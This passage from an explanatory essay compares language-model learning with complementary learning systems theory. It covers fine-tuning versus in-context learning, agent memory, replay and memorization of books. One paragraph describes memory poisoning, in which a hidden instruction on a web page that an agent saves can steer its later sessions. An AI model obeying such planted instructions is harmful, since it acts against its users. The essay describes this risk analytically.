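*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a model can use new facts after fine-tuning and when the facts are in its context window. James McClelland, one of the founders of CLS theory, is a co-author. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents and put the same documents into the context window of a version they had not fine-tuned. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in context, because the documents interfered with one another in longer contexts. Both versions got the same multiple-choice questions, and the option to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The documents were about fictional people or used nonsense words, so the model could not have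 learned the answers earlier.

The clearest result concerned reversed relations. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had shown that a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" fails to answer who A's son is, a failure they named the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues used that team's descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" for Daphne Barrington. In the 3,600 training examples, the name always came before the description for one group of celebrities, while a second group appeared in both orders. The test described a celebrity from the first group and asked the model to choose the name from four options.

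Guessing would score 25 percent. With the examples in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero.

The model scored worse than chance because fine-tuning had taught it to give certain names after a description, and it chose one of those names regardless of the description. The training rule explains the rest of the result. An example that begins "Daphne Barrington is" adjusts the weights to make the film more likely after the name, but no example makes her name more likely after the film.

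The gap was smaller on the other tests:

| Test | Training material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity descriptions | 3,600 examples | Nearly perfect from context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Reversed comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 100 comparisons, 10 examples of each | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | 69 examples | Context much better, fine-tuning somewhat above chance |
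| Facts about 110 linked categories, disguised with nonsense words | 2,200 short documents | Context moderately better, fine-tuning above chance even on reversals |
| Categories for which the documents gave only the parent category | The same documents | Hard for both |

Fine-tuning probably did better on the linked categories because related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. If the documents mention that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

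Learning from context also has limits. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy from context fell considerably, much as the rats learned new flavour pairs quickly only in a familiar arena. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse from context than after fine-tuning. The researchers also invented a mathematical procedure resembling calculus and tested it with different numbers of worked examples. Learning from context generally worked better when there were few examples. With more examples, fine-tuning improved, as CLS theory would suggest for a slow learner, while learning from context stayed about the same.

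A model can store reversed facts in its weights if they appear in its training data. Researchers put documents in a model's context, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than learning from the documents in context.

The study used only Gemini 1.5 models, which are now old. Lampinen and colleagues expect the pattern to extend to other models, since earlier work had found both the reversal curse and successful reversal in context in several models.

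The result doesn't fit the simplest version of the mapping well. In CLS theory the slow system generalizes and the fast one keeps particulars, but here the model generalized more flexibly from facts in its context. However, the skill of reversing a relation was learned during the original training and is in the weights, while the context supplied only the particular facts. The hippocampus may also help people link separate episodes, so flexible inference from recent material doesn't by itself rule out the comparison.

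### Learning now what may be useful later

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett described rats that seemed to learn things they had no immediate use for. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will wander through a maze and ignore the food and water in it. If it returns hungry, it hurries to where the food was. Psychologists call this latent learning.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are poor at latent learning and that the reversal curse is one example. They trained small networks from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included 20,000 facts in one direction and the reversals of 19,800 of them. They held out the other 200 reversals for testing. The networks could reproduce the original facts and could reverse a fact if it was in their context, but they scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals.

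Another test used 4,096 secret codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. The networks were trained on the full table for every code, but for some codes they were never trained to use certain entries. They could reproduce the tables, and they could encode a message when the table was in the context window. Without the table there, they failed on the entries they hadn't been trained to use.

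The researchers then added a relevant training document to the networks' input, along with some irrelevant ones, and the networks did very well on both tests. Adding only irrelevant documents didn't help much. A modern chatbot could sometimes supply this help itself by writing out the code table before using it, because whatever it writes becomes part of its context.

Retrieval depended on an ability the network first had to learn in its weights. In the reversal experiment, one training document in eight contained the same fact in both directions, so the network could learn to use one part of a document to complete another. When the researchers removed these documents, the network with retrieval scored about 12 percent on the missing reversals. The equivalent change lowered the score on the code test to about 6 percent.

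Results were weaker in a simulated version of the rats' maze. Each maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals during training. Retrieved memories helped the program reach the other five, which it had often passed, but it did much worse on these than on the familiar goals.

The researchers always included a useful document among those they added. A working system has to find that document itself, a problem the researchers deliberately set aside. The experiments therefore show what retrieval could do if the search worked, which current software cannot guarantee.

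The 1995 theory explained how a fast store protects old knowledge while the neocortex learns. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus has a similar second benefit, since a stored episode might let an animal use an old experience for a purpose it didn't have at the time. Some studies found that damage to the hippocampus or the tissue around it impairs latent learning, but others found kinds of latent learning that may not depend on that region.

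### Word pairs and a pattern from the dentate gyrus

One possible sign that in-context learning works like the hippocampus is a change in how the model represents the things it learns. When people repeatedly see pairs of pictures, the two pictures in a pair can come to produce less similar activity in the dentate gyrus if they are moderately similar, but not if they are very similar or very different. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, looked for the same pattern in six open models with one to nine billion weights.

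They repeated a pair of tokens in the context many times, then gave the first token and checked whether the model predicted the second. Accuracy reached 90 to 100 percent. They measured how alike the model's internal signals for the two tokens were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and calculated

change = similarity after learning − similarity at the first presentation

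Pairs with low initial similarity moved closer together. Pairs that started between about 0.55 and 0.75 moved apart, but only after accuracy had levelled off, and the most similar pairs barely changed. This roughly matches the pattern in people. The tokens in a pair also separated more when the second resembled many other words that could have followed the first, as if existing vocabulary were competing with the new pair.

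Two of the models later began to forget the pair, one after 40 repetitions and the other after 3,000, even though the text still fit in their context windows. A model can therefore get worse at using material that is still in its context.

Kolling and colleagues caution that the models are not substitutes for people. They examined mainly the last layer of each model and chose tokens by numerical similarity, not meaning. These models have no hippocampus or separate fast store, so moderately similar items can separate without either. The pattern may appear in any learner that has to avoid confusing such items, so it is weak evidence for the mapping.

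### Memo or memory?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, often over many sessions. Agents commonly save notes between sessions. For example, the Reflexion agent stores written criticisms of its own mistakes, and the Voyager agent saves skills as code. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that developers shouldn't confuse this kind of storage with learning.

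They compare it with a diary. Someone who writes down a lesson benefits only when she consults the diary and recognizes that the entry applies. Someone who has absorbed the lesson has it everywhere. An agent's notes may grow for years, but its weights at session *t* are still the weights it started with:

θₜ = θ₀

Xu and colleagues add a mathematical argument about how many notes an agent would need. Imagine a hospital agent that has to know how drugs combine in pairs. With *k* drugs, the number of pairs is

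*N* = *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2

The agent's store contains the correct answer for *n* of the pairs, and it always finds a stored answer. For the remaining pairs, the model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. Suppose that it gets at most a fraction *a* of these right. Its overall accuracy is then at most

(*n* + (*N* − *n*) × *a*) ÷ *N*

To reach a target accuracy *T*, the store must contain at least

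*n* = *N* × (*T* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

For 100 drugs there are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60 percent of new pairs right and the target is 95 percent, the store must hold 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.875 of the pairs, which is 4,331.25, or 4,332 rounded up. The model would get about 371 of the other 618 pairs right, for a total of about 4,703 correct out of 4,950, just over 95 percent.

With 200 drugs there would be 19,900 pairs, and the store would need 17,413 examples. Doubling the number of drugs therefore roughly quadruples the notes. The result is very sensitive to how well the model handles new pairs:

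| Accuracy on pairs not in the store | Examples needed for 95 percent overall, with 100 drugs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,703 |
| 60% | 4,332 |
| 80% | 3,713 |
| 90% | 2,475 |
| 94% | 825 |
| 95% | 0 |

A learner that finds the underlying rule can need far fewer examples, because the number it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many drugs there are. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is the product of two numbers plus a secret constant, calculated on a clock with 101 hours. On that clock, 5 × 30 is 49, so if a training example gives the answer for 5 and 30 as 56, the constant must be 7. The learner can then work out every other answer.

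This example also shows the argument's main weakness. A model that can do the arithmetic could work out the 7 from a single retrieved note, without any change to its weights. Its accuracy on new pairs would then be close to 100 percent, and the bound would no longer apply. Xu and colleagues agree that better prompts or longer contexts can remove a limit like the 60 percent one, which they present as an assumption to be measured for each task.

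They can prove such a limit when the answers follow no rule. If each pair's result is random, examples of other pairs don't help, so the model can only guess. Fine-tuning can't predict new pairs in that case either. For tasks that do have a rule, their corrected proof guarantees a lasting limit only under extra conditions. One is that the possible rules give different answers for a substantial share of the pairs.

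The comparison also considers the limits of reading from context but treats learning through weight changes as ideal. Nanda's small network needed thousands of passes through its training sums to learn a rule that fits on one line. In the celebrity experiment, the fine-tuned model failed to learn that a relation has a reverse. Changing the weights allows a model to acquire a rule but doesn't ensure that it will.

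Experiments so far don't generally favour either method. Xu and colleagues cite one that found similar results from fine-tuning and in-context learning on unfamiliar kinds of data, when both used the same model and a few examples. In another, agents did better when their reflections were stored in the weights, especially on types of question they hadn't seen before. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing budgets.

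The narrower claim about persistence doesn't depend on the bound. An agent that loses its notes performs as it did on the first day, however well it used them.

### Where the mapping fails

A model processes the contents of its context window with the same weights that hold its general knowledge, whereas the hippocampus has its own circuitry. Russin and colleagues confirmed that a newly initialized network can't learn from context, and the latent-learning experiments showed that a network may need suitable training before it can use what it retrieves. The curvature edit described earlier removed most of the models' ability to recite memorized text but only slightly reduced their ability to find facts in a supplied text. Reading from context therefore seems to depend mainly on the general part of the weights.

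Jia and colleagues describe the hippocampus as an index that binds together elements of an experience stored across the neocortex. Such a trace would be of little use without the neocortex it reactivates. A retrieval store, by contrast, usually holds the words themselves, which anyone who opens the file can read. They don't fade or become a summary over the years unless the software rewrites them.

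Stored text is easy to inspect and delete, an advantage that Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but attackers can plant false memories in it. If an agent saves material from web pages automatically, a hidden instruction on one page can affect later sessions. Xu and colleagues give the chance of at least one such entry after *N* encounters as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance per encounter and nobody removes bad entries. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance after 1,000 encounters is about 63 percent.

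The difference between the store and the weights also affects the equivalence argument. A person who reads a novel once and then discusses it resembles a model with the novel in its context more than a model in training, except that the person keeps some lasting memory of the book. Training does have a lasting effect on the model, but through a different process. A novelist who wants her book removed from a retrieval store can ask the operator to delete a file, but removing the book is much harder once it has affected the weights.

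The most important difference is still that, by default, a model doesn't store anything from the context in its weights, so an agent with a notes file is much like H.M. with a notebook. Learning from context can even reduce how much a model stores in its weights.

Russin and colleagues showed this by having a network sort 64 lines, covering every combination of eight lengths and eight orientations, into two categories. In one version, a simple rule decided the category, such as whether the line was short. In the other, the category depended on length and orientation together. The researchers showed the network 32 of the lines, either one category at a time or with the categories mixed, and tested it on the rest.

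The network had already trained on many similar tasks with simple rules, so it could pick up a new rule from context. When the rule was simple and the categories came one at a time, it was nearly perfect immediately. Because errors drive weight changes and it made few errors, its weights hardly changed. With the harder categories, learning from context failed, and the errors changed the weights much more. If the examples also came one category at a time, the network forgot the first category while learning the second.

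People show a similar tradeoff. Working memory helps them learn simple associations quickly, but they retain them less well, apparently because they make fewer of the errors that slower learning depends on. This supports comparing the context window with working memory. The network also learns better when examples come one category at a time, but this is weaker evidence because its earlier training presented tasks that way.

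## Replay, forgetting and moving new knowledge into the weights

To retain new material without a notes file, a model has to change its weights. A developer could train a new model from scratch on the old and new text together, but that costs too much to repeat every month. Continuing to train the finished model on the new material alone is far cheaper. When McClelland and colleagues did this to a tiny network with facts about penguins, its knowledge of other birds suffered badly. Models with billions of weights have a similar problem.

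### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and it could answer only 4 percent of the questions about them beforehand.

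The model learned twenty facts in sequence, with 24 training steps for each. Training adjusted an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which the researchers merged into the model before starting the next fact. In one version, they repeated a single sentence in two fixed formats. In the other, they used 24 different examples that reworded the fact, asked and answered a question about it, described a consequence, or contrasted it with common knowledge.

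After training on the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1 percent of the questions about the first nineteen, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3 and 37 percent.

The damage also extended to knowledge unrelated to the new facts. Even with the varied examples, the less damaging of the two methods, the average score fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent on 100 questions that tested mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow formatting instructions.

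To find out what determines whether the model retains a fact, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact and then ten more, varying the teaching method separately for the first fact and the later ones. The model correctly answered 8 or 9 percent of questions about the first fact when they taught the later facts as repeated sentences, and between 44 and 48 percent when they used varied examples. The method they used for the first fact made no clear difference. Similarly, in the penguin experiment, whether knowledge of the robin survived depended on how the penguin was taught.

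Some facts the model seemed to have forgotten had left traces. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact, but the sentence stating it typically kept 69 percent of the gain in log-probability that training had produced. About two thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later, so the model may have retained the older facts but answered with newer ones. The researchers call this evidence indirect because they did not recover the facts.

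The experiments also did not control for how far each method moved the weights. Repeating one sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference in results. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may forget more or less than it does.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested a way to limit the overlap between facts by changing only a few slots in a large memory for each new fact, much as pattern separation uses few cells for each event. The model learned more than it did with the alternative methods and lost less on tests of other knowledge.

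### Mixing old material back in

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay, which mixes old training data with new, the most widely used defence against forgetting. But most companies don't publish their old training data.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models write their own replay material. A language model has learned to produce text like its training data, so a frozen copy of it can supply passages on demand. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to reduce

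error on new material + λ × change in predictions on replayed text

The constant λ sets how strongly the training protects old behaviour. The penalty measures how much fine-tuning has changed the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. If the original model gives "sat" a probability of 0.8 and "slept" 0.2, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the probabilities don't change, the penalty is zero.

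A small model trained on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and clock arithmetic, one after another, lost each skill as it learned the next ones. When it also replayed its own output during training, it kept all four. The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, and about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model generated text that included the title of a clinical trial, a piece on the origins of Cinderella and some Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding the penalty on self-generated text almost eliminated that loss.

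Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing any English. Most of their experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights, so the Verilog result is the main evidence that the method works at a larger scale.

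Developers already use replay on much bigger models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included some of its original training data and text generated by the model before fine-tuning.

Replay can also happen by accident. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with one to eight billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after their cutoff, and five improved on events before it. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

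Öncel and colleagues attribute this largely to how the web is collected. Only about 30 to 40 percent of the page addresses in the new data had never appeared in an earlier collection, so the models were training on a good deal of old material along with the new.

Even so, the averages hid many lost answers. The model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, changed from wrong to right on 26.0 percent of the true-or-false questions about earlier events and from right to wrong on 9.3 percent. Across 191 such comparisons, the losses roughly followed

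share of answers lost = 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 percentage points

We would therefore expect a training run that corrected 20 percent of the answers to turn another 14.5 percent from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right.

### Replaying only what resembles the new item

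Replay is also a difficulty for CLS theory, because a night is too short for the neocortex to interleave everything it knows with every new experience. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022), in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, proposed that the neocortex needs to replay mainly the old items that resemble the new one. Bruce McNaughton also co-authored the 1995 theory.

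In one experiment, a network that could already sort small pictures of clothing into eight categories learned a ninth, boots. When it trained on boots alone, it forgot sneakers and sandals sooner than trousers, because the training changed weights that the network also used to recognize other footwear.

To measure resemblance, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity for each category and compared the averages. They then drew old pictures in proportion to their category's similarity to boots, so sneakers and sandals came up most often. They compared this with four other ways of training:

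| Training pictures | Pictures per round | Boots recognized | Sneakers and sandals recognized | Accuracy on all nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100% | 1.3% | 13% |
| All nine categories equally | 54,000 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Small sample, all nine equally | 350 | 82.2% | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| Small sample, extra boots, old categories equally | 350 | 93.2% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
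| Small sample, extra boots, old categories by similarity | 350 | 93.6% | 90.6% | 86.4% |

The similarity-weighted sample did as well as the full set with 154 times fewer pictures per round. It needed two rounds instead of one, so the network processed 77 times fewer pictures in total.

The savings varied with the new category. When a network trained on eight categories of animals and vehicles learned to recognize cats, it processed 31 times fewer pictures than with full interleaving. For cars, it processed 49 times fewer, probably because cars resemble only a few of the old categories, such as trucks, while cats resemble all the other animals. A much deeper network, already trained on 90 categories, processed 95 times fewer pictures when it learned to recognize trains. Saxena and colleagues expect the savings to grow with the number of unrelated categories a learner knows, and people know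 a very large number.

These figures are numbers of pictures, not measurements of time, and the method still drew its old examples from a stored training set. Saxena and colleagues suggest combining it with replay that the network generates itself, so that the network would need to keep only an average activity pattern for each category.

They propose that in the brain, a new experience leaves the neocortical cells it activates more excitable for a while. During sleep, the hippocampus replays the new event, and the neocortex spontaneously reactivates old memories that share those cells. This would select the right memories without a search, but their simulations use image classifiers and so cannot test this hypothesis about the brain.

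People also experience more interference between similar things than the usual contrast with machines suggests. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* challenges the view that people and networks learn successive tasks by fundamentally different mechanisms. When two tasks are alike, a network adapts its existing internal patterns, which speeds up learning the second task but worsens performance on the first. When the tasks differ, it forms new patterns, learns more slowly and forgets less.

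### One reading or many wordings

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a model could use a fact it had just learned. The fact was that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, and they asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The right answer is no, because the cold would melt it. Under lenient grading, a model could get credit for merely stating the fact, but strict grading required it to answer the question.

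After training on a repeated sentence, models could recite the fact but often could not use it, and they scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. With varied examples, the gap was 3 or 4 points. Repeating the sentence for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve scores on the harder questions. Training for 192 steps on 24 differently worded restatements and simple questions cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of these examples involved working out a consequence of the fact.

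This is probably because training on a single sentence only has to make certain words more probable after certain other words, as with the reversed celebrity descriptions in the last section. If the same fact appears as a question, a warning and a comparison, a shortcut that fits one wording fails on the others, so the weights have to change in a way that works for all of them.

Someone who reads the Zorvathine sentence once can answer the nitrogen question immediately, but a model also does well with the sentence in its prompt. Qwen3-4B answered 91 percent of questions this way, under lenient grading. Testing the reader a month later would be a fairer comparison with the model's weights, because by then the reader might remember an odd metal but not its name or melting point.

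According to CLS theory, a person's neocortex may also need many varied exposures, but replay supplies most of them. A model in ordinary training gets only the wordings in its data. This difference depends partly on what developers choose to supply. O'Neill and colleagues used another language model to write their varied examples, much as Lampinen and colleagues did with reversed facts.

### Systems that copy the two-store design

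The model in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* comes closest to the theory. Its slow learner is a variational autoencoder, a network that here compresses a picture into a list of 48 numbers and learns to redraw it from the list. Its fast learner is a modern Hopfield network, which stores patterns and, from any starting point, moves step by step until it settles on one of them.

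The researchers tested it on small pictures of handwritten digits, which arrived in five stages of two digits each, with about 12,000 pictures per stage:

1. The autoencoder trains on pictures of 0 and 1.
2. The Hopfield network stores the compressed lists for 5 percent of those pictures, about 600.
3. When the next two digits arrive, the Hopfield network starts from random noise and settles on a stored list, which the autoencoder turns back into a picture.
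4. The autoencoder trains on redrawn old pictures and real new ones in equal numbers, and the cycle repeats.

After all five stages, a separate program recognized the correct digit in 89.71 percent of the autoencoder's redrawn test pictures. The figure was 67.75 percent for an autoencoder trained in the same order without replay and 95.55 percent for one trained on all ten digits at once. The Hopfield network kept pictures of the same digit further apart than the autoencoder did, as the theory predicts for the hippocampus.

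The researchers put fidelity to the brain's memory functions above engineering performance, though they say that the parts do not match the brain one to one. One mismatch is that the model's autoencoder restored partly covered digits better than its Hopfield network did, although the hippocampal region CA3 is usually thought to complete partial memories. Recognizing ten digits is also a very small task compared with what a brain or a chatbot does.

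Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, only borrow the design. Their system, CLAM, gives a chatbot lasting memory of its conversations with one user. A second network reads the chatbot's internal signals for each conversation and updates a summary of fixed size, in which each slot changes by the rule

new summary = (1 − g) × old summary + g × new conversation

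This is the running average from the account of slow learning, with g in place of the learning rate ε. But the second network sets g separately for each slot and each conversation, so it can overwrite one slot and preserve another. The network then converts the summary into an adapter that changes the chatbot's weights, without any training at that point. Ordinary software also retrieves passages from the old conversations.

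Suri and Manocha trained the second network on about 900,000 synthetic conversation histories and tested CLAM on three open models with two to seven billion weights. On 1,540 questions about long conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 51.6 percent with both retrieval and the adapter, 40.6 percent with retrieval alone and 22.0 percent with the adapter alone. The adapter helped most when retrieval had missed the relevant passage, but most of the combined score still came from retrieving the exact record. Mem0, a system that stores extracted facts as text, scored 50.4 percent. On a second test with the same model, Mem0 scored higher than CLAM, 49.7 against 43.4 percent, though that test had only 173 questions and the gap could be chance. CLAM had a clearer advantage in speed, building its memory between 3 and 151 times faster than the text-based systems.

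In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) also take inspiration from sleep. Their model alternates between taking in new material and a two-stage sleep phase. In the first stage, it switches on unused weights in its slowly changing layers and trains them to reproduce what its faster layers have learned. These extra weights address the shortage of capacity that Marek and colleagues found. In the second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model trains on practice material it has generated. The team reports that the sleep phase helped in tests of learning facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and learning tasks in sequence.

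### Which differences engineering could remove

People keep learning while they use what they know, whereas developers usually train a model in one long phase and then freeze it. Freezing is a choice, and it is convenient because users then get the version that the developer tested. Öncel and colleagues found that most of the benefit of an update came in the first third of training, so they recommend short, repeated runs. Replay can limit forgetting if the model has spare capacity, and software can write the extra wordings. Objections to the equivalence argument that rest on any of these differences could therefore become outdated.

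It is less clear what engineering could do about choosing what to keep. A person's brain favours some experiences over others, as Kumaran and colleagues illustrated with the child and the aggressive dog, and a reader can also decide to reread a chapter or learn a poem. *EVAF* tries to give a language model something similar. It moves an item into the weights only if the item both surprises the model and carries a strong emotional charge:

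chance of storing = σ(*k*₁ × (charge − threshold₁)) × σ(*k*₂ × (surprise − threshold₂))

With σ as in Engram's gate, an item that scores low on either measure rarely gets through. The system typically stored something on 3 to 8 of 210 turns. In tests on GPT-2, the smallest of four models, the stored material later appeared in an average of 54 percent of freely written replies, compared with 1 percent for the unchanged model. The result varied so much between the four runs that it was not statistically significant. Settings that worked for GPT-2 also caused catastrophic forgetting in larger models.

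*EVAF* measures emotional charge outside the model, using either a simple rule or a separate program that classifies the sentiment of a text. A developer chose that program and set the thresholds, just as a developer chooses the documents for ordinary training. Better engineering could make the selection more like a person's, but the developer would still set the standard for what is worth keeping.

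## How much people and models remember word for word

Developers choose a model's training data but not which passages the model will later be able to recite. In lawsuits over training, authors have described language models as copying machines that hold every work they trained on, and companies have answered that the weights contain only statistical correlations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

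### A window that slides through a book

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 books at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including famous novels, a few obscure works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

They took the first 100 tokens of a book, gave a model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved 10 characters forward and did the same again, until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes about 27,000 overlapping tests. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

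*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

This product is usually tiny. Even if a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90 percent, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The researchers counted a continuation as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

To check that lucky guesses could not reach this threshold, they ran the test on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one novel, none of about 62,000 passages reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold is much higher, at one in a thousand, so the method probably misses some memorized text but rarely counts text that a model has not memorized.

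Most models memorized very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion weights and memorized the most, could continue only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3 word for word. For most of the 200 books, the text extracted from it covered less than 2 percent of the book. Hardly any model reproduced more of the play *M. Butterfly* than its copyright notice. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel.

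The next table uses stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Share of book covered, *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
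| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the last column, the model would produce the exact 50 tokens on at least every second attempt, on average.

Extracting a novel this way requires about half of its text as prompts, so the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*. The model wrote out a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports recovering long, nearly verbatim passages from commercial models.

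Exact matching also misses passages that a model recites with small slips. In a follow-up, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper and colleagues found a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly, but versions within five small changes of it had a combined probability of 86 percent. By that standard, which is closer to how we judge a person reciting a poem, models have memorized more than the 2025 figures suggest.

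### What makes a passage stick

Repetition has the clearest effect on memorization. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could continue four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, that very likely appeared elsewhere in its training data. The seven largest models in the study all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites quote.

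In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues removed all duplicates from a collection of web text, cut it into 64-token passages and trained small models on it. When the collection was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the collection grew, the share they could complete fell until it matched the share for passages they had never seen, so ordinary prediction could explain all the remaining successes.

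Larger models generally memorize more, but models of similar size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B covered more than three times as much of *Harry Potter* at the 1 percent threshold as the older Llama 1 65B. It also covered about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 percent for DeepSeek's model and 6 percent for Alibaba's, which are similar in size. The companies' training choices, such as how thoroughly they remove duplicates, probably account for part of the difference.

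Distinctive wording alone does not seem to be enough to make a model memorize text, though Feldman's hoatzin example might suggest that it is. Every novel has sentences that appear in no other book, yet researchers could recover little of most of the novels in the study. Morris and colleagues also trained models on random strings, which are as distinctive as text can be. The models memorized them, but only with enormous repetition. In a million training steps of 2,048 strings each, every string in a set of 16,000 appears about 128,000 times.

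Models reproduce more memorized text when given longer prompts. With prompts of 50 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 percent of *Beloved*, and with 800 tokens it covered nearly 80 percent. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall the third verse of a song until they have sung the first two.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris and colleagues used the random strings to measure, in bits, how much a model can memorize in total. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, specifying one token takes 11 bits and a whole string takes 704. Because the strings are random, a model can only memorize them, as with the random picture labels that Zhang and colleagues used.

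If a trained model gives a string the probability *p*, someone with access to the model can describe the string in −log₂ *p* bits. The model therefore supplies

bits held = 704 − (−log₂ *p*)

A model that has learned nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so describing a 64-token sequence takes 704 bits, and the model holds none of them. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, the description takes only 64 bits, so the model holds the other 640.

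The researchers added up these bits over a whole training set, then repeated this with larger sets. The total rose with the size of the set up to a ceiling. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete strings. The average across models was about 3.5 bits per weight, and the researchers' overall estimate is 3.6. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the added bits were not used for memorizing.

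Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about 2 bits per weight when they learned invented facts, and the networks that Song and Ye trained on random data stored about 0.8. The number evidently depends on the model, the data and the training.

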